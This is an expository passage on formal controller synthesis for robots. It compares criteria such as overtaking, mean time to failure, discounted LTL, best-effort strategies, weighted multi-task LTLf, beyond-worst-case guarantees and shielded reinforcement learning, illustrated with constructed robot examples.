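A designer who knows only that the run will be long can compare strategies without choosing $T$. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) say that one strategy overtakes another if it has the better probability on every horizon beyond some point. The robot with a slip rate of 0.0001 overtakes the one with a rate of 0.01, although both have a value of 0.

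The point beyond which one system is more likely to survive than another can come too late to matter. One of their examples, adapted here from reaching a target to avoiding a failure, compares two machines. Machine X fails with probability 0.11 at every step. Machine Y fails with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.10 at each later one. Y overtakes X because it is more likely to survive any horizon of 53 steps or more, but by then each machine has only about a 0.2% chance of still working. On average, X lasts 9.1 steps and Y lasts 6.

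Overtaking doesn't always determine which strategy to choose. Two strategies may each do better than the other on infinitely many horizons, so neither overtakes. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also construct an MDP in which every strategy is overtaken by another.

### Time to failure

The average time to failure needs no horizon at all. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, use it for walking robots, which are certain to fall eventually on sufficiently rough ground. Let $m(s)$ be the expected number of steps until failure from state $s$ under a fixed controller. It is 0 in the failed state, and elsewhere

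$$m(s)=1+\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,m(s').$$

These are linear equations, so a computer can solve them directly once it has divided the machine's continuous states into a finite number.

One example is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, rolling downhill. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it rolls forever. If the slope varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel eventually fails to complete a step, but only after about 643,600 steps on average. Its probability of rolling forever is therefore zero, the same as for a wheel that stops after ten steps.

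The wheel's starting speed soon stops mattering, and the wheel then fails at a nearly constant rate. Its average time to failure therefore gives a good estimate of its chance of surviving a shorter period, about 0.998 for 1,000 steps. For other machines, the average can be high even when early failure is likely. A machine that breaks at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise lasts a million steps has an average of about 500,000 steps, higher than that of a machine that always lasts 400,000.

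Byl and Tedrake also designed a controller that maximises a two-legged walker's average time to failure. They treated the ground as random rather than adversarial. In the adversarial version, the controller would maximise the lowest average time to failure that any modelled environment could cause.

### Discounting late failures

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, argue that for a system that never stops, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. Discounted LTL builds this preference into the specification by giving each run a score between 0 and 1. With a discount factor $\lambda<1$, "always safe" scores $1-\lambda^n$ if the system first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails. "Eventually at the depot" scores $\lambda^n$ if the robot first arrives at step $n$, and 0 if it never arrives. The controller maximises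 the average score.

For "always safe", the average score is still a probability, namely the probability that the robot stays safe until its run ends. If $\lambda$ is again the probability that the run continues at each step, then $1-\lambda^n$ is the probability that the run ends before the failure at step $n$. A run lasts 1,000 steps on average if $\lambda=0.999$.

Discounting also makes learning easier, because a tiny unknown risk has little effect on a discounted score. Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for discounted LTL in MDPs, although none exists for LTL in general. Their result does not cover games with an adversary.

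However, discounting can turn a prohibition into a mere preference for delay. Suppose the only way to the depot leads through the hazard, so no run satisfies $\Box\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{depot}$. In discounted LTL, a conjunction gets the lower of its two scores. A robot that drives through the hazard and reaches the depot at about step $n$ therefore scores about

$$\min(\lambda^n,\;1-\lambda^n),$$

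which is highest when $\lambda^n=0.5$. With $\lambda=0.999$, the optimal robot waits about 693 steps and then drives into the hazard. A robot that stays out of the hazard forever scores 0, because it never delivers.

The robot also needs enough memory to count to 693, and a higher discount factor requires a longer count. With a single discount factor, finite memory is enough, and Alur and colleagues show how to turn the formula into ordinary discounted rewards. If the formula's operators have different discount factors, the robot may need infinite memory, and they say that how to compute an optimal controller is then an open problem, even for a known MDP.

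### When the adversary can always block

The guaranteed probability can be 0 even for a machine that never fails, if the adversary can always stop it. Suppose two doors lead to the depot and the adversary can keep both shut. No controller can guarantee any positive probability of delivery, so a controller that keeps the robot at its charger is optimal, even though the robot would stay there on a day when both doors were open.

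In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) look for a controller that does not needlessly prevent its own success in games without chance. Strategy $\sigma_1$ dominates $\sigma_2$ if it succeeds against every environment strategy that $\sigma_2$ succeeds against, and strictly dominates $\sigma_2$ if it also succeeds against at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates.

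A robot that stays at the charger never succeeds, but one that waits to go through door A succeeds whenever someone opens it in time. Waiting at the door therefore strictly dominates staying at the charger, so staying is not a best-effort strategy, even though its guaranteed probability of success, zero, is the highest possible.

A best-effort strategy always exists. If some strategy wins against every environment, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so the designer loses no guarantee by requiring a best-effort strategy.

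Best-effort strategies can be defined equivalently by the status of the goal after each history. The goal is winning if the controller can now guarantee it, pending if the controller can achieve it only with help from the environment, and losing if it can no longer be achieved. A best-effort strategy always keeps the best status available. If someone removes door A from its hinges, the goal changes from pending to winning, and the robot then has to follow a strategy that guarantees the delivery.

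An algorithm based on this definition first finds the winning states, from which the controller can guarantee the goal, and a strategy that does so. For the remaining states, it finds a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated. The controller follows the cooperative strategy until it reaches a winning state and then switches. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, the same as for ordinary synthesis. For finite-run goals in a separately described domain, *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) reports a running time that is doubly exponential only in the size of the goal and singly exponential in the size of the domain.

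Best effort is a weak requirement, however. Waiting at door A forever and waiting at door B forever both qualify, even if door A opens every hour and door B is bricked up, as long as the model allows door B to open. Each strategy succeeds in some modelled environment where the other fails. Aminof and colleagues note that two such strategies cannot be ranked without further information. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) also discusses dominant strategies, which do at least as well as every alternative in every environment, but the two-door example has none. A designer with records of how often the doors open can use them to choose among the best-effort strategies.

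Best effort can also put safety at risk. Suppose the only way to the depot is a corridor where the adversary can push the robot into the hazard. The formula $\Box\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{depot}$ is then pending, since the robot would succeed if the adversary left it alone. A best-effort controller must therefore enter the corridor, even though the robot would be safe at the charger. If protecting the robot matters more than delivering the parcel, the designer should first restrict the controller to actions that guarantee safety and then ask for best effort on the delivery.

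### Counting violations

If the machine can recover from a violation, the designer can count violations instead of treating the first one as the end of the task. Niu and Clark do this for specifications of the form $\varphi\wedge\Box\psi$, where $\psi$ might mean "not touching an obstacle". When no controller can satisfy the whole formula, they allow violations of $\psi$ but assign them a cost. Among the controllers with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying $\varphi$, they choose the one with the lowest worst-case average cost of violations.

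This also works for the two slipping robots if they can drive out of the hazard and continue. Their violation rates are 0.0001 and 0.01 per step.

Niu and Clark's method prioritises the task over safety. If one controller satisfies $\varphi$ with probability 0.901 and another with probability 0.900, the method selects the first, regardless of how many obstacles it hits. This may be acceptable when a collision would only scratch a bumper, but not when it would injure someone.

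### Completing as many tasks as possible

A specification often combines several tasks, and the adversary may be able to block only some of them. Blocking one is enough to reduce the guaranteed probability of completing them all to 0. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) therefore give each task a weight and look for a controller that completes as much as possible.

In their example, a robot has five rooms to visit, all worth the same. One path leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment sets a switch that lets the robot visit either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. No strategy can guarantee all five rooms, and the best choice depends on what the designer wants to maximise:

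| Method | What it maximises | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | Weight of the tasks it can name in advance and always complete | Visits Room 1 |
| Max-observation | Lowest total weight completed on any run | Takes the other path and visits two rooms |
| Incremental max-observation | The same, but after every history | Also looks for chances to visit more than two |

Max-guarantee suits tasks that are useful only if someone can rely on them in advance, such as a delivery a customer has planned around. Max-observation counts whatever the robot has completed by the end.

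The incremental version uses what the environment has already done. After reaching Room 2, the robot can continue to Room 3 or turn towards Rooms 4 and 5. Both choices fulfil the original guarantee of two rooms, so ordinary max-observation may pick either. The incremental method picks Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three rooms.

Max-guarantee and max-observation have the same worst-case complexity as ordinary LTLf synthesis. Cao and colleagues tested all three methods on synthesis competition problems that they adapted to include several tasks. The methods solved a large fraction of the problems within the time limit, and the incremental version was about as fast as ordinary max-observation.

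The weights need care if safety is one of the tasks. If avoiding the hazard and visiting each room all have weight 1, the robot will enter the hazard whenever this guarantees visits to two more rooms. If avoiding the hazard has weight 1 and each of the five rooms has weight 0.1, the robot will never enter the hazard if it can avoid it, because the rooms' total weight is only 0.5. Such weights are easier to set than the penalties for violations discussed earlier, because a small probability of a violation can't be obscured by averaging.

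The games also have no randomness, so a room the robot can reach with probability 0.99 counts as one it cannot guarantee reaching. If the adversary can block every room, all strategies again score 0, and the designer needs the best-effort criterion to choose among them.

### Getting stuck as the optimal plan

The charging robot described by Bozkurt and colleagues has a positive maximin satisfaction probability, but the optimal strategy favours unwanted behaviour. Under the specification $\Diamond\Box\,\text{charging}$, going down guarantees 0, because the adversary can keep pushing the robot into the workspace. Going up is optimal because it guarantees 0.1, the probability of getting stuck at the charger. Most owners would prefer a robot that gets pushed away and drives back to one with a 10% chance of never moving again.

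One way to find out whether the minimum is to blame is to replace it with an average. Let $r$ be the probability that a robot that reaches the charger in working order eventually stays there for good. It is 0 against a persistent adversary and 1 if nobody interferes. The satisfaction probabilities are

$$\text{down: } r,\qquad \text{up: } 0.1+0.9r .$$

Going up is better for every $r$ below 1, and the two choices are equal at $r=1$. Averaging therefore leads to the same strange strategy, unless the environment's behaviour depends on which way the robot came. This happens because the formula counts a stuck robot as a complete success.

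Keeping the minimum and changing the formula solves the problem. Swapping the operators gives $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charging}$, "charging again and again". A robot that goes down can now guarantee success with probability 1, because it can return from the workspace every time. But so can a robot that goes up, since a stuck robot is still charging. The designer also has to say that the robot should work. In this game, a robot that is switched on at the charger is both charging and working, while a stuck robot only charges. Under the formula

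$$\Box\Diamond(\text{charging}\wedge\text{working}),$$

going down guarantees 1 and going up only 0.9. If the adversary switches the robot off at the charger, the robot can switch itself on again.

Discounting the original formula would not have helped. The discounted version scores a run by its best unbroken period of charging, and periods that are longer or start earlier score higher. With discount factors of 0.99, a one-step visit to the charger scores at most 0.01, while going up scores at least about 0.1.

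In a slightly different game, taking the minimum over environments would cause the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the robot is destroyed if it goes up and does not get stuck. Going up then succeeds with probability 0.1 in every environment, and going down succeeds with probability $r$. A designer who believes $r$ is 0.9 would send the robot down, but the maximin controller still goes up.

### A guaranteed floor

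When maximising the minimum probability is too cautious, a designer can require a certain worst-case result and then optimise something else among the controllers that achieve it. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère et al., 2014) describes this approach, called beyond-worst-case synthesis. The controller must meet a hard limit against every environment and also perform well on average in a probabilistic model of the environment.

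A constructed example shows what this can gain. A robot must deliver medicine to another floor within 60 minutes. The ramp always takes 40 minutes. The lift takes 5 minutes once it comes, and according to past records it comes with probability 0.2 each minute, but an adversary could hold it forever. These are the results of three plans:

| Plan | Average time if the records are right | Longest possible time |
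|---|---|---|
| Always take the ramp | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Wait for the lift as long as necessary | 10 minutes | No limit |
| Wait up to 20 minutes, then take the ramp | 10.3 minutes | 60 minutes |

The pure worst-case plan is to take the ramp, and the pure average plan is to wait for the lift. The third plan is nearly as fast on average as waiting for the lift, and it meets the 60-minute limit whatever happens to the lift. Of these two results, only the average, 10.3 minutes, depends on the records. The third plan requires the robot to keep track of how long it has waited, and under attack it takes 20 minutes longer than using the ramp from the start.

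### Learning inside a set of safe choices

Sometimes the designer cannot state the second aim in advance, for example because it depends on the preferences of the people who work with the robot. For such cases, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, first compute a permissive strategy, which gives the controller a set of allowed actions in each situation instead of a single action. Every run that stays within these sets satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. The controller then uses reinforcement learning to find which allowed actions earn the most reward.

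The specification holds during and after training because the robot only tries allowed actions. A badly designed reward can make the robot slow or annoying, but it can't make the robot violate the specification.

Whether the robot finds the best reward depends on the specification. For safety formulas such as $\Box\neg\text{hazard}$, there is a maximally permissive strategy, which allows everything that any winning strategy could do, so the learner can find the winning strategy with the highest worst-case reward. For many other formulas, any finite description of the allowed actions leaves out some winning strategies, and one of these may earn a higher reward than any the learner can find.

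Wen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that earns 10 for each step it spends in one room but must eventually move to another, where it earns nothing. No optimal strategy exists, because staying one step longer always earns more, but staying forever violates the specification. Wen and colleagues instead conclude that an optimal strategy needs infinite memory. Setting a deadline for the move solves the problem and sacrifices little reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that leaves after 44 steps earns 99% of what it would earn by staying forever.

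The method requires a strategy that satisfies the specification on every run, and Wen and colleagues assume a game without chance. If a random slip can violate the specification, there may be no such strategy. Enforcing a minimum probability is harder than forbidding certain actions, because the controller would have to track how much its earlier actions have already lowered the guaranteed probability. Ten successive actions that each lower it by 0.01 lower it by 0.10 in total.

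### Sure and almost-sure requirements

In games with chance, a designer can require one specification to hold on every run and another to hold with probability 1. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, study this combination for turn-based games in which both specifications are parity conditions, which can express any LTL specification.

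The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a robot must stay in contact with its base, either by receiving radio messages or by driving back. A message arrives with probability 0.5 each minute. The hard requirement is that the robot keeps making contact on every run, even if no message arrives for an improbably long time. The softer requirement is that, with probability 1, the robot eventually stops having to drive back.

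If the robot always waits 20 minutes for a message before driving back, contact never ends. But the chance of a 20-minute silence is about one in a million, so over an endless run the robot will drive back infinitely often. Waiting forever for each message would avoid the trips but break the hard requirement on a run where the radio stays silent.

The robot can meet both requirements by waiting up to 21 minutes for the first message, 22 for the second, 23 for the third and so on. Each wait still has a limit, so contact never ends. The probabilities of driving back after these waits are $2^{-21}, 2^{-22}, 2^{-23}$ and so on, which add up to about one in a million, so with probability 1 the robot drives back only finitely many times.

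This plan requires the robot to count messages forever, and no plan with finite memory can replace it. Doyen and Guha note that infinite memory is necessary in general, even without an adversary. In this example, an easy practical compromise is for the robot to always wait up to 60 minutes, which requires only a timer and makes it drive back about once in $10^{18}$ waits.

Deciding whether a controller can meet both requirements is coNP-complete. The earlier algorithm checked every memoryless strategy of the opponent, which always takes exponential time. Doyen and Guha's recursive algorithm produces a controller when one exists, which the earlier algorithm did not do.

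Adding requirements makes the problem harder still. In *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) consider requirements to reach or avoid certain states, each either with probability 1 or with positive probability. If the controller must meet all of them, deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete, and one side always has a winning strategy. If the designer combines both kinds of requirement using "and" and "or", in some games neither side has a winning strategy. Every controller strategy then loses to some adversary strategy, but no single adversary strategy defeats them all, so the outcome depends on who commits first.

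### Floors below certainty

Many machines cannot guarantee anything with probability 1, so their designers need to set a minimum probability below 1. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) considers an MDP without an adversary. It first maximises the probability of avoiding a set of bad states, and then the long-run average reward on the runs that avoid them. No single Markov reward can express this priority for safety in general.

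Giving safety strict priority can sacrifice a lot of reward, because a one-in-a-billion increase in the probability of safety outweighs any amount of reward. When failure is certain in the long run, as it is for the slipping robots, there are almost surely no safe runs for the second step to average over, so the method has nothing to optimise. The designer would have to set a bounded horizon first.

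One can instead set the floor slightly below the best guarantee. In the two-route example, lowering the floor from 0.85 to 0.80 lets the robot take route A on one delivery in nine, chosen at random. This raises its success probability on quiet days only from 0.90 to 0.91, while an attacker who responds to the route can now reduce it to 0.80. The trade-off is much better in the lift example because the robot can try the risky option first and still fall back on the safe one.
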